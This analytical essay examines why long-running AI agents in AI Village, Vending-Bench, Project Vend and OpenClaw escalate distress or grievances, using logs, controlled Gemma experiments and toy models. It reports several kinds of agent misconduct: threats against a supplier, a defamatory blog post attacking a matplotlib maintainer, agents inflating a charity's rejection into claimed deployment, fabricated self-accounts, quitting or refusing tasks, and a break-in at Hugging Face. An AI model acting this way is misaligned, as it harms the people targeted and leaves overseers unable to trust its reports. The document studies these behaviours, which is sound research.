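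But the Village comparison can't separate a model's temperament from its skill, and training shapes both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also bad at clicking, so it probably had more failures to complain about than the Claudes did. The agents' notes differ too, since each agent writes its own.

Other long-running experiments don't fit the pattern of calm Claude models and despairing Gemini models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the FBI, Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened its supplier, and Claude Haiku 4.5 devoted its radio station to protest and tried to quit. Soligo and colleagues tested only one Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, so these cases don't contradict their results. But they suggest that a model's family is a poor guide to its behaviour, and that a test of seven consecutive rejections can't show everything a model might do over months of running a business.

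The evidence on newer Google models is mixed. AI Village reports that during its June 2026 intervention, Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro play a game to take its mind off things, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wanted to calm the situation. Neither seems to have believed in the adversary. Yet on its radio station, Gemini 3.1 Pro complained of a "digital blockade". Soligo and colleagues note that Google's own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro mentions the model using a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated. The title of Dhoot and colleagues' paper implies that a newer Gemma is harder to provoke. If so, Google may have trained the trait out of Gemma while traces of it remain in Gemini.

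### Why a complaint would last for months

A tendency learned in training may explain why Gemini grew increasingly distressed when other agents with the same scaffold did not, but it is much less clear how it could sustain one complaint for months. The weights don't change during a run, so a fixed tendency predicts roughly the same reaction each time the same thing goes wrong. It doesn't explain why Gemini blamed a broken machine in July and an intelligent enemy the following June. The weights also couldn't contain the "chat-to-calculator bug", which Gemini named long after its training had ended.

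Someone who blames training can argue that Gemini kept complaining because it kept running into the same problems. If a model misclicks every day and reacts badly each time, it will complain every day, even with no memory of the day before, and a reader of the logs may mistake the complaints for one long grievance. That would explain the steady supply of bug reports, but not the recurring names and theories, which Gemini must have got from its notes or other records of its past.

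The research on Claude also casts doubt on whether a mood could last inside the model. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for activity that would represent a character's mood throughout a conversation, whatever the topic, and found nothing convincing. The vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers suggest that a model which sounds consistently unhappy may be looking back at earlier text and reactivating the same emotion each time, though they can't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed. Once a scaffold clears the context window, the model has only the earlier text that the notes and other records supply.

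Training and notes may therefore work together. In the toy model of distress, training could affect both the reaction to new events ($b$) and the share of old distress that returns through the notes ($g$). A model's reaction to its own old complaints is as much a trait as its reaction to a misclick. Two models could then respond differently to the same bitter note, one by fixing the problem and the other by adding more complaints. Further tests by Soligo and colleagues support this, at least for the transcript, since Gemma's frustration grew much less when it could not see its earlier replies.

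Gemini's later history is another reason to doubt that temperament is the whole explanation. In June 2026 it believed it was under attack, and by the autumn it was writing poems and thanking Claude for its help. Unless Google changed the model in between, its weights were the same both times.

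## The case that the surroundings drive it

If Gemini's weights stayed the same between June and the autumn of 2026, its circumstances are the obvious place to look for an explanation. On this view, agents escalate because the same problems keep recurring, nobody helps, and the scaffold gives them no way to stop. The notes would only record bad working conditions, and an agent without notes would sound much the same after working in those conditions for long enough.

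### A mission with no end

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run in Vending-Bench met all of these conditions. Sonnet wrote to an executive team, to "All Departments" and to the FBI, but in the simulation that Backlund and Petersson describe, only wholesalers with real email addresses reply. The support team Sonnet was looking for did not exist. Sonnet also had no tool for closing the business, so its closure notice was only an email. A run ended only after 2,000 messages or ten days of unpaid fees.

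Refusing to work did not help either. Simulated time moves forward when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that only writes text presumably stays on the same day, pays no more fees and never goes bankrupt. Consistent with this, Sonnet's lowest final net worth in any run was $476, the same sum it listed as "under attack" at message 411. That left only the message limit to end the run, although this run stopped early, at message 1,076, for a reason the paper does not give.

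The scaffold replied to every message that lacked a tool call with "Continue on your mission by using your tools." Sonnet described its own silence in message 471. If reminders and replies mostly alternated after that, it received this line about 300 times before the run ended.

The reminder contains no news about the delivery, and its wording does not depend on what the agent has just written. Sonnet had explained that it no longer had a business to run, but the reminder implied that it still did, without giving a reason. Sonnet could not obey without giving up that belief, and staying silent only brought the same reminder again. It could refuse again, but a plain refusal had already failed. People in this position tend to raise their voices or appeal to a higher authority. Sonnet refused first on its own authority, then speaking as a federal database, and then as the laws of physics. Its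 printed responses kept getting grander, although it had promised to give the same response to any further message.

Each refusal also stayed in the transcript for a while, so the next one had a more extreme example to follow. In the toy model of distress, the reminder would keep $b$ above zero while nothing was happening in the shop, and the transcript would replace the notes in $g$.

A simple experiment could test this account by copying the run at the point where Sonnet gives up. One copy would get the usual line, another a suggestion to check its inbox, and a third a tool for ending the run. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered once it reopened an email, so the second copy might well recover too. Soligo and colleagues ran a related control on chat models, replacing rejection with neutral feedback.

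However, the reminder can't explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's threats against its supplier, because Haiku sent them with its email tool and the scaffold sends the reminder only when an agent uses no tool. Haiku's surroundings contained other irritants: a supplier whose answers it found evasive and a fee of $2 a day.

Backlund and Petersson varied the fee, with five runs of GPT-4o mini at each setting. At $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee, the most regular source of pressure, did not keep the agents working. They sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. The experiment measured sales, not language, so it doesn't show whether the agents sounded calmer without the fee.

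### Complaints from other agents

Agents in the AI Village get few messages from people and many from other agents. Binksmith explains that every prompt includes recent messages from the group chat. The staff usually divide the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the other agents. If an agent says that a website is broken, the others in its room read the claim alongside the record of their own recent actions.

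Kozobarich and Horwitz believe that Gemini's ideas about bugs spread to the Claudes. The Geminis reported faults under technical-sounding names such as "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization", and the Claudes gradually stopped trusting what they could see for themselves. They then stopped attempting tasks they could do, because they had come to believe that the environment was broken. Kozobarich and Horwitz compare this to learned helplessness, a term from psychology for giving up after repeated experience of having no control. The Claudes, though, seem to have given up at least partly because of the Geminis' reports rather than their own experience.

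The agents eventually became suspicious of the staff too. At various times, agents believed that the administrators were gaslighting them or committing the "industry standard 'blame the user' fallacy". Once they falsely convinced themselves that the staff had not spoken to them for two months. Beliefs like these are hard to correct from outside, because if a staff member explains that a supposed bug was a misclick, the explanation looks like another case of blaming the user.

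Kozobarich and Horwitz give no dates or counts for the spread, and the Claudes also made their own mistakes, so some of them could have reached the same conclusion without Gemini. The names Gemini invented would be better evidence of spread than the beliefs, because two agents are unlikely to come up with "Phantom Edit Desynchronization" independently. Anyone with the Village dataset could look up the first use of each name, see which agents repeated it, and check whether those agents had run into the problem themselves.

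If agents do take up one another's complaints, two of them could escalate together even though neither would alone. Suppose that two agents face the same trouble, and that each takes up a fraction $h$ of the other's expressed distress, $E_n$, as well as a fraction $g$ of its own:

$$D_{n+1} = b + g\,D_n + h\,E_n$$

The numbers are again only illustrative. With $b = 2$ and $g = 0.6$, an agent on its own levels off at a score of 5. If $h$ is 0.5 and the two agents are equally distressed, each one's next score is $2 + 1.1\,D_n$, and both reach the top of the scale in the fifth session. Wiping both agents' notes would set $g$ to zero, but their scores would still settle at 4, twice the level that events alone would cause, because the agents would still read each other's complaints.

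Other agents can also help. A calm partner adds almost nothing to the score, and one that checks the facts can lower it, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did when they tested Gemini's network in June 2026. But Gemini had kept believing its theory through weeks in the same chat as these calmer agents, and gave it up only after the staff asked the others to help.

### Elation overnight

In the second phase of Project Vend, two agents drove each other's mood up instead of down. One of them, Claudius, ran a shop that was then just a small fridge in a corner. Anthropic had given it a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, to put more pressure on it to perform. Claudius had to report to Cash in a Slack channel for the agents, and Cash set sales targets and urged it to "Build the empire".

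Anthropic published part of an overnight exchange between Cash and Claudius. Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and said that in 12 hours and 47 minutes the business had gone from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and offered "the ultimate final response and conclusion", then repeated Cash's figures in its own summary with more superlatives.

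Cash and Claudius kept declaring the matter finished, but each declaration was a new message for the other to answer, so they were in effect sending each other continuation prompts. The reminder in Vending-Bench had no emotional content, so all the drama came from Sonnet, whereas Cash and Claudius each received enthusiasm and returned more of it. Customers were presumably asleep, so little outside news could account for the increasingly enthusiastic tone. Anthropic shows only two messages, too few to establish how steadily the tone climbed through the night.

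This case suggests that such loops have no built-in tendency towards despair. They can also amplify triumph if the conversation starts out triumphant. Training probably also contributed. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic notes that their conversation resembled the "spiritual bliss attractor state", a drift into spiritual themes that it had described in its report on Claude 4. Two copies of one model are likely to share its leanings and less likely to notice them.

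The elation also appeared in the records, where Claudius listed "27 notes chronicling ultimate journey" among its achievements. Anthropic does not report clearing those notes before firmer prompts curbed the overnight chats. This suggests that changing the instructions can be enough, although the model also changed during this phase.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Most of the opponents in these cases were simulated or imaginary, but in February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun became hostile toward a real person, Scott Shambaugh. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs.

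Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an agent on their own computers. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, OpenClaw puts several plain text files into the prompt every time the agent takes a turn, so the agent does not choose whether to read them. One of these files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, and the agent can edit it. OpenClaw also wakes the agent periodically when nobody has written to it.

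Rathbun had proposed replacing a slow function in three places in matplotlib's code. The agent reported that this cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was meant for human contributors. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had found and benchmarked the improvement himself and written it up as practice for beginners, which took him longer than making the change would have. Matplotlib also requires a human in the loop for new code. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

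Rathbun responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words. In it, Rathbun accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and insecurity, and complained that the project had accepted his 25% improvement but refused Rathbun's 36% improvement. Rathbun linked to the post under the closed proposal and added, as Willison (2026) reports, "Judge the code, not the coder."

In a second post dated the same day, *Two Hours of War*, the agent described all this as a war (Rathbun, 2026). It listed the attack under the heading "Counterattack" and included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among its lessons. Its next steps included watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". A later session that read this post would have found a named opponent, a theory of his motives and a plan.

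By Rathbun's account, it went from submitting code to a public battle within two hours. That left little time for a grievance against Shambaugh to build up from session to session. But Rathbun's persona file already contained instructions on how to react to opposition.

The agent's anonymous operator came forward about a week later and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh reproduces long extracts from the operator's account along with the file. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work, so a post about the rejection was to be expected, though not an attack. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator denies having ordered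 the post or read it in advance. (In the extract on Shambaugh's site, one of these denials reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing.)

The file seems to mix text from OpenClaw, the operator and perhaps the agent:

| Line in the persona file | Probable origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "This file is yours to evolve." | OpenClaw | The default file has the same sentence |
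| "Have strong opinions." | OpenClaw, with later changes | The default file has "have opinions" |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | Operator | The spelling mistake and the human tone |
| "Always support the USA 1st ammendment" | Probably the operator | The same signs, but the operator does not know when the free speech entry was added or changed |
| "Don't stand down." | Unknown | The operator does not know when this was added or changed |

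The agent's own additions to the file are the least certain part. Shambaugh suspects the agent edited the file because many lines read like AI writing, the default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator claims to have supervised the agent very little. The operator also said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and absorbed some of what it read there. The file's edit history might settle who wrote what. Shambaugh had asked to see it, but he received and published only a single version.

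That version tells the agent not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it, so the agent could easily read a closed proposal as bullying. Nothing in it tells the agent to attack anyone, and it includes "Don't be an asshole" and "Charm over cruelty". Rathbun targeted Shambaugh because he rejected its proposal. He had objected to the contributor being an AI agent, not to its code, so Rathbun searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and then wrote about prejudice.

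The persona file is therefore hard to assign to a single explanation, because the operator's lines are part of the agent's surroundings, while any lines the agent wrote are stored notes. The role of the model's training is even harder to assess, because the operator switched between models from several companies and the published extracts do not identify which one wrote the attack.

It is also uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it did, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was only pretending to be an AI. He found that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in, which supports the view that the agent acted alone. But he has no logs beyond the account's GitHub activity, and the operator is anonymous. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About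 AI Generated Article* calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that humans were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. If the operator did order the attack, we can learn little from the case about how agents come to hold grievances.

The grievance did not keep growing either. Within the same 59 hours, Rathbun published "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". DeepakNess quotes the agent as saying there that it was "de-escalating" and would read project policies before contributing. Shambaugh knows of no further attacks. Rathbun had recorded "Fight back" as a lesson in an earlier post and soon did the opposite. This counts against the idea that a stored grievance must keep growing, unless the agent never reread that post.

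Other people may have helped to end the episode. The post drew criticism. The operator says that when the agent reported this, they told it, "you should act more professional". It is unclear whether that message came before the apology. In a later comment, the agent confirmed that it had received corrective guidance only after the incident, but the same comment was muddled about whether it had an operator.

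### Agents that stay calm

Most agents in these surroundings do not escalate. Matplotlib had evidently seen enough automated contributions to need a policy on them, but Shambaugh describes the attack on him as the first of its kind. In the Village, the Geminis are the exception. Binksmith reports that the staff ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 on a different scaffold for four months and noticed no major difference in competence, but they did not compare the two copies' moods.

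Agents with the same scaffold and identical computers can still run into different amounts of trouble, because some miss buttons more often than others. DeepSeek-V3.2, a text-only model in the Village, cannot misclick because it cannot see its screen and works through typed commands. If misclicks cause the complaints, DeepSeek should report fewer imaginary bugs than other agents do. Those reports would be easy to count, but differences between the models' training would complicate the comparison.

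Vending-Bench offers a better comparison, because it ran the same model several times in the same simulation. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs. In its second-shortest run, it failed to understand how to stock the machine, as it had in the run that ended with the FBI, but this time it blamed the location. It wasted time looking up permits for a new site, trying to get a tax number and arranging meetings with vendors, but Backlund and Petersson report no meltdown. The model and the surroundings were the same in both runs, so neither can fully determine how an agent reacts. Small differences early in a run may decide which explanation the agent settles on, and that explanation then leads to the later trouble.

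Someone who blames the surroundings can answer that successful runs prove little, because an agent that keeps using its tools never receives the reminder to continue. The relevant agents are those that thought they had failed and were told to carry on anyway. Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in that position, and both became dramatic. OpenAI's o3-mini received the reminder over a stretch of about 1,300 messages and stayed polite, but it thought it was still advancing from day to day, so the reminder did not contradict anything it believed.

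That leaves very few cases for judging the effect of the reminder. Gemini 1.5 Flash could add some, since it failed within a few days in four of its five runs without selling anything. But Backlund and Petersson print none of its messages, which may have been as desperate as Sonnet's or unremarkable.

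## The case that the logs overstate the escalation

The known breakdowns are the ones somebody chose to publish, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's unprinted messages are an example of what gets left out. A sceptic can accept that every quotation is genuine and still doubt that agents grow more distressed over time. On this view, people have picked the most dramatic passages from long, mostly dull logs, sometimes using summaries that another AI model wrote, and have mistaken a style of writing for a worsening mood.

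### A few days out of thousands of hours

Vending-Bench covers up to 45 runs but quotes mainly from those that went worst. In the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro is known for its plea in July 2025, its withdrawal from the chess tournament that December and its manifesto in June 2026. Those are three episodes from 419 days and more than 2,000 active hours, and a misclick that Gemini corrected without complaint doesn't get a blog post. Binksmith admits that the staff can publish only "a fraction" of what the agents do and that they miss a good deal of it themselves.

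Tekofsky, who works on the AI Village, calls it an "existence proof, not a controlled experiment" in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. During the T-shirt contest, Gemini recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and came to expect that the next misclick would be another bug. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have done the same, but does not answer.

Anthropic was similarly careful about Claudius, the AI shopkeeper that believed it was human. It would not claim "based on this one example" that the economy will fill up with agents having identity crises. It concluded more narrowly that models are unpredictable over long stretches of work, and it warned that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. One episode shows that such things happen, though not how often, and the fact that they happen matters more if a company is running thousands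 of copies of the same model.

The best available count of emotional language supports the sceptical view. In September 2025 AI Digest scored the chat messages of 12 agents with VADER, a tool that rates text using a list of positive and negative words. Every agent's messages were mostly neutral, with under 6% negative sentiment. Gemini, the Village's most famous complainer, had made its plea two months earlier, but its negative score was barely higher than o3's and lower than Claude Opus 4.1's.

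But an average over several months can hide one bad week. If an agent's language is normally 5% negative and rises to 15% for one week out of 22, its average rises only to about 5.5%. Gemini's scores over time do show a peak, around 15 July. AI Digest connects the peak with Gemini's plea, but Gemini published the plea on 9 July and got help the next day. Unless the plot is too coarse to separate the dates, Gemini's chat was most negative several days after the help that supposedly cured its distress.

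A word list also misses some of the relevant behaviour, since it would score hundreds of messages announcing "I will wait" as neutral. The count covers only chat, not memory, and ends before the chess tournament and the manifesto.

Some figures on AI Digest's page about Gemini don't fit its reputation. Gemini agreed to 96% of the 450 requests other agents made of it in the period counted. The page puts Gemini's chat messages at 21 an hour over its whole time in the Village, but at 1.6 an hour in a chart of 16 agents, where only GPT-5 sent fewer. The chart may cover a recent period, after the worst of the loops. If so, how talkative Gemini appears depends on which months are counted.

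The staff have done a proper count of intentional deception. Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of agents' thoughts and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did, or about one in 1,700. A similar count for mood would score each of an agent's sessions for frustration, hide the dates from the scorer, and list the real faults in each session beside its score. Researchers could do this with the full transcripts, which the staff opened to them in June 2026. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing the transcripts.

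### Stories about the agents

Many readers know the Village through its timeline recaps, which Claude models write. The staff remarked that "Claude recaps are so dramatic" when they introduced *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. The count of 58 documented attacks comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6's recap of the June 2026 intervention and does not appear in the staff's own account.

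Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the agents that helped Gemini that day, and the recap presents it favorably. It tells DeepSeek to stop distracting Gemini and gets a perfect score in the game *Zork I*. AI Digest's recap ends with Gemini's new network node running after about three hours. The AI Village staff's version puts the breakthrough at nine minutes, then reports that Gemini "went straight back to fighting the UI". AI Digest's recap has a much happier ending partly because the two accounts end at different points.

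Agents are no more reliable about themselves. The staff had earlier asked four of them to describe an event they had organized the day before. Three invented many of the details, and only Claude Opus 4 got it right. The staff then asked Gemini for its story of the T-shirt contest and checked it. Besides the imaginary bugs, they found two errors in timing. Gemini wrote that it had listed its shirt with only a day left, but it had done so several days earlier. It also described Opus as playing a "dark overlord" while Gemini was still struggling to open an account, but Opus took up that role only after Gemini's shop was open. Both mistakes add suspense. The story is therefore weak evidence of how those weeks went, though the plea itself is better evidence, because nobody had asked Gemini to write it.

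The agents' visible thoughts raise a similar problem. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a second model rewrites Gemini's thoughts, which is consistent with Tekofsky's description of the agents' thoughts as summaries. The rewriting could explain the breezy tone of Gemini's thoughts, but Kozobarich and Horwitz also consider that Gemini may know it has misclicked and choose to report a bug anyway. In that case, its complaints in chat would be partly insincere. They can't tell which explanation is right without the raw reasoning. One of their examples of Gemini's arrogance, "elementary stuff really", also comes from the thoughts, so the second model may have written it.

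People who watch the same agents also describe them differently. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe Gemini 3 Pro as paranoid and at war with its inbox, but Tekofsky writes that it persists through setbacks "without expressing distress". They also disagree about facts. Asterisk describes agents that hallucinated a document, searched for it for a day, and accused the staff of gaslighting them when told it did not exist. Tekofsky, in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, describes what seems to be the same episode, but says the document was real. The agent o3 had forgotten to name the file, so the staff couldn't find it either. If she is right, one of the Village's best examples of shared paranoia began with agents correctly believing that the document existed.

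### Drama as a genre

The sceptic's last argument is that an agent may simply be continuing a dramatic text. *LLMs roleplay characters* describes the persona selection model, a theory that post-training teaches a model to treat everything it writes as the work of a single character. On this theory, an agent that finds two desperate entries in its notes would have a good idea of what sort of character it is playing and what text comes next. It would write a third desperate entry to match the first two, even if little had gone wrong that day.

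Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose the model starts out treating a work log as nine times as likely as a drama, and a desperate entry is five times as likely to occur in a drama as in a work log. After $n$ such entries, the odds in favour of drama are

$$\frac{P(\text{drama})}{P(\text{work log})} = \frac{1}{9}\times 5^{\,n}$$

The probability of drama is 10% with no desperate entries, 36% with one, and 74% with two. Training on text rewards a model for behaving as though it did this calculation, although no model does it explicitly.

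Gemini's retraction in June 2026 is good evidence for the genre explanation. Gemini retracted its claim that it had an adversary, but wrote that "the watch is no longer a solitary one" and titled the correction "A New Doctrine". A reader who judged only by the tone could have missed that it was a retraction.

The Village agents also escalated their claims in cheerful writing, in this case sales pitches. In the autumn of 2025, the Claude agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Only Heifer International replied, and it declined. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces what followed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, this claim grew until Claude Opus 4.1 was telling other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Heifer had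 sent no good news to justify this, and Opus had the rejection in its memory the whole time, next to Sonnet's claim. According to Asterisk, the agents had also written the supposed validation into memory as something to include in all future outreach.

The agents' language escalated more than new events explain, and stored notes are one likely reason, but none of the agents sounded unhappy. This supports the sceptic's view that language can escalate without anything like a worsening mood. It also supports those who blame the notes, because the agents were building on claims they had written themselves.

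The genre explanation has the same double effect on Gemini's case. If an agent writes in despair because its notes are despairing, rereading them has shaped what it writes, whether the result is called a mood or a style. Tekofsky gives the example of an agent with 37 interface errors in its memory. If the staff explain that it only misclicked, that adds one line to a memory with dozens of lines about errors, and the agent will probably blame the interface again. An agent can also use its notes to push itself towards a different kind of story. Gemini's memory later included reminders not to get discouraged or blame technical problems on its surroundings.

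The explanation is also too flexible, because it would fit almost anything Gemini wrote next. A drama can build to a siege, end in a humbling or turn into a tale of redemption, and Gemini has written all of these. The explanation also doesn't account for where the first two entries came from. The Claudes have the same kind of memory, but they mostly kept work logs.

### What the agents did

The tone of an agent's complaints matters less when its behavior also changes. Gemini withdrew from the chess tournament, which a summarizing model can't have invented. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky recalls a week when the Village's goal was to play as many games as possible. The other agents played perhaps one to five each. Gemini tried about twenty and declared all of them broken, including an idle game (one that largely plays itself) at which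 it was doing extremely well. It quit that game because the page would not scroll, although there was nothing to scroll to.

Agents can give up without sounding distressed. Asterisk reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, after a run of short sessions with technical faults, kept promising that this time it would make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The staff eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents. A search of the logs for despairing language would probably miss this kind of quitting, so selecting examples by tone may hide some trouble as well as exaggerate it.

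Contacting outsiders is another visible action, but it is not by itself a sign of distress. Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff, and Gemini posted its plea publicly, but the Claudes attempted about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks while in excellent spirits. Refusing a task is not necessarily a sign of distress either. When the agents played a game with a secret saboteur, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to be the saboteur because the others might catch it and stop it from working on the game, which is a sensible reason and not a grievance. A useful count of refusals or emails would have to record why the agent acted, and determining that involves some of the same difficulty as interpreting its words.

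Extreme actions seem to be rare in the Village. The staff wrote *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026) after OpenAI's agents, many or all of which were working on impossible tasks, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Village had 27 agents by then, and the staff had not seen impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty, drive the agents to desperate strategies. The staff treat Gemini 2.5 Pro as the exception, though it struggles with easy tasks as well as hard ones. They also acknowledge that they chose observations in hindsight to match the incident, and that they have more data than they can process.

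Gemini returned to working on the Village's goals after the June intervention. That change is harder to explain by selection or style, though the staff found Gemini no better at the goals than before.

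## What happens when a model cannot see its own earlier words

When Gemini quits a tournament, the logs don't show why. One way to find out is to hide a model's earlier words from it and see whether its distress still grows. If training or the surroundings drive the escalation on their own, hiding the words should make little difference. If the model is reacting to its own complaints, or continuing a dramatic text it started, the escalation should mostly stop.

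Nobody seems to have published this test for an agent with stored notes. The closest evidence is a pair of controls that Soligo and colleagues ran on the larger Gemma model, in conversations where a user rejects every answer. They scored whole sets of replies, so the results don't depend on a selection of dramatic passages.

### Two changes to the rejection test

In the first control, the user sent neutral prompts such as "Continue", "Okay" and "Go on" instead of rejecting Gemma's answers. Gemma worked on the same impossible puzzles for several turns, but its average frustration score stayed at about 1.7 out of 10. Almost no replies reached 5, the threshold for high frustration. On requests taken from real chats, the average stayed near 0.2.

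So repeated failure upset Gemma only when someone told it that it had failed. Soligo and colleagues believe that Gemma knew its answers were wrong even without the rejections, but it could also have read "Okay" as a sign that the user was satisfied. Neutral prompts also do not keep every model calm, as Sonnet's reaction to the automated reminder in Vending-Bench shows.

In the second control, the user rejected every answer as before, but "[Previous response omitted]" replaced each of Gemma's earlier replies. Gemma could see the puzzle and a growing list of rejections, but nothing it had written. Its average score on the puzzles rose from 1.7 to 3.4. By the fifth turn, about 14% of its replies scored 5 or more, compared with about 80% in the ordinary test. The effect on requests from real chats was even smaller.

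| | Gemma sees its earlier replies | Gemma sees only the placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| User rejects every answer | About 80% of replies score 5 or more; average reaches 5.5 | About 14% score 5 or more; average rises from 1.7 to 3.4 |
| User sends neutral prompts | Almost none score 5 or more; average stays at 1.7 | Not run |

(The 80% is approximate. Elsewhere, the same researchers put the share at over 70% by the eighth turn, which is also when the average reaches 5.5.)

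Gemma's training and the hostile user are not enough to explain its frustration, because hiding its replies made such a difference. Its own words are not enough either, because its frustration did not rise under neutral prompts. The rejections do have some effect by themselves, since the average doubled even when Gemma could not see its replies.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

The distress cannot be divided into separate shares for the rejections and the model's own words, because most of it depends on both. Of 100 replies from late in the ordinary test, about 80 are highly frustrated. Without the rejections, almost none would be, so the rejections seem to account for about 100% of the effect. If Gemma could not see its earlier replies, about 14 would still be highly frustrated, 66 fewer than before, so its own words seem to account for 83%. These shares add up to 183% because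 replies that depend on both causes are counted twice.

The shares add up to more than 100% because those 66 replies needed both causes and are counted in each share. Only the other 14 have a single identifiable cause, the rejections. Saying that Gemma's own words cause 83% of its distress would be as misleading as saying that they cause none of it.

The missing fourth condition, neutral prompts with Gemma's earlier words hidden, would not change this. If the two causes simply added up, letting Gemma see its earlier words would raise its share of highly frustrated replies by 66 points whether or not the user was hostile. But under neutral prompts the share was close to zero even with those words visible, so hiding them could not have lowered it by 66 points.

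The cutoff at 5 does exaggerate the difference, because a reply that scores 4 counts as calm. On average scores, hiding Gemma's replies removed a little over half of the rise. The toy model of distress, $D_{n+1} = b + g\,D_n$, can use these averages if $n$ counts turns instead of sessions. Hiding the replies sets $g$ to zero, so the score of 3.4 is a rough value for $b$ under repeated rejection. If the ordinary test had nearly levelled off at 5.5, then

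$$5.5 = 3.4 + 5.5\,g, \qquad g \approx 0.4$$

Distress levels off at $b/(1-g)$, so with this value of $g$, seeing its own words multiplies the distress that the user causes in the model by about 1.6. Because the two causes multiply, seeing its own words adds little distress when the user causes little. The same calculation predicts an average of about 1 for the condition that nobody ran.

The estimate of 0.4 is well below the 1 that amplification requires, which suggests that Gemma's own words produced strong carry-over from turn to turn but no runaway growth. The estimate is crude because the averages may come from different turns, and a few conversations could have kept escalating while the rest levelled off. But the neutral control also supports the absence of runaway growth for mild frustration. If $g$ had been above 1, Gemma's first mild apologies would have built up over the conversation,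 and they did not.

### Tone or failed attempts

The placeholder hid both Gemma's apologies and its failed calculations, and either could have made the next reply more frustrated. Soligo and colleagues suggest that seeing earlier incorrect answers amplifies frustration and that mildly emotional replies make stronger ones more likely. They could have separated these effects by removing the emotional language and keeping the calculations, but they did not run that version.

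Other research shows that failed attempts can reduce a model's accuracy whatever their tone. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models made more mistakes on later turns when researchers planted more errors in their history. Context length could not fully explain this, and larger models were affected too. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models answered difficult multiple-choice questions after seeing wrong answers from the user or from themselves. More than 75% of their incorrect choices repeated one of those wrong answers. Seeing an answer also made models more confident, even when the answer was wrong.

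Recognizing the mistake does not always help. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested models that had correctly judged an earlier draft to be wrong before trying again. On the number puzzle Game of 24, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse with the draft than without it, while models in Nvidia's Nemotron family partly recovered. An agent that notes "my last attempt was wrong" may therefore still be drawn back to that attempt if it can see the details.

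The user rejected everything in Gemma's puzzles, so extra mistakes could not lead to extra rejections. An agent's failures do depend on its actions. If it copies a wrong click from its transcript, the click fails again and gives it another failure to complain about. Its own words would then increase $b$ as well as feeding back through $g$, so the Gemma test may understate their effect on agents.

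The placeholder also shortened the conversation, which could have helped by itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this in a study of task performance, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replaced models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", then repeated the test with the word repeated to match each reply's original length. Across 264 conversations scored from 0 to 1, scores improved by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one. Length made almost no difference there, so it is unlikely to explain most of the large drop in Gemma's frustration.

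A third control is more relevant to stored notes. Soligo and colleagues put the whole history into a single user message, with Gemma's earlier replies introduced by "Previously you responded". By the eighth turn, 77% of replies scored 5 or more and the average was 5.7, much as in the ordinary test. Gemma's earlier replies evidently affected it even when they were no longer presented as its own turns in a chat. Notes reach an agent in a similar form, as text the scaffold inserts into a prompt. But this message contained every rejection and failed attempt in full, whereas an agent's notes contain only what it chose to write down.

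### Starting from distressed text

Researchers can hide a model's earlier words to test how distress builds up. Soligo and colleagues also tested whether models could calm down after a reply had already expressed distress. They took replies that scored 7 or more, cut off the last 200 tokens, had Claude paraphrase the rest, and then had several models continue the text.

The repaired Gemma still produced highly frustrated text in 38% of these continuations, a lower rate than the original Gemma's and similar to the base model's. No model in the test recovered reliably. Retraining had made Gemma much less likely to start a spiral, but was much less effective against one that had already begun. A calm model could therefore still have trouble if it inherited a distressed agent's history.

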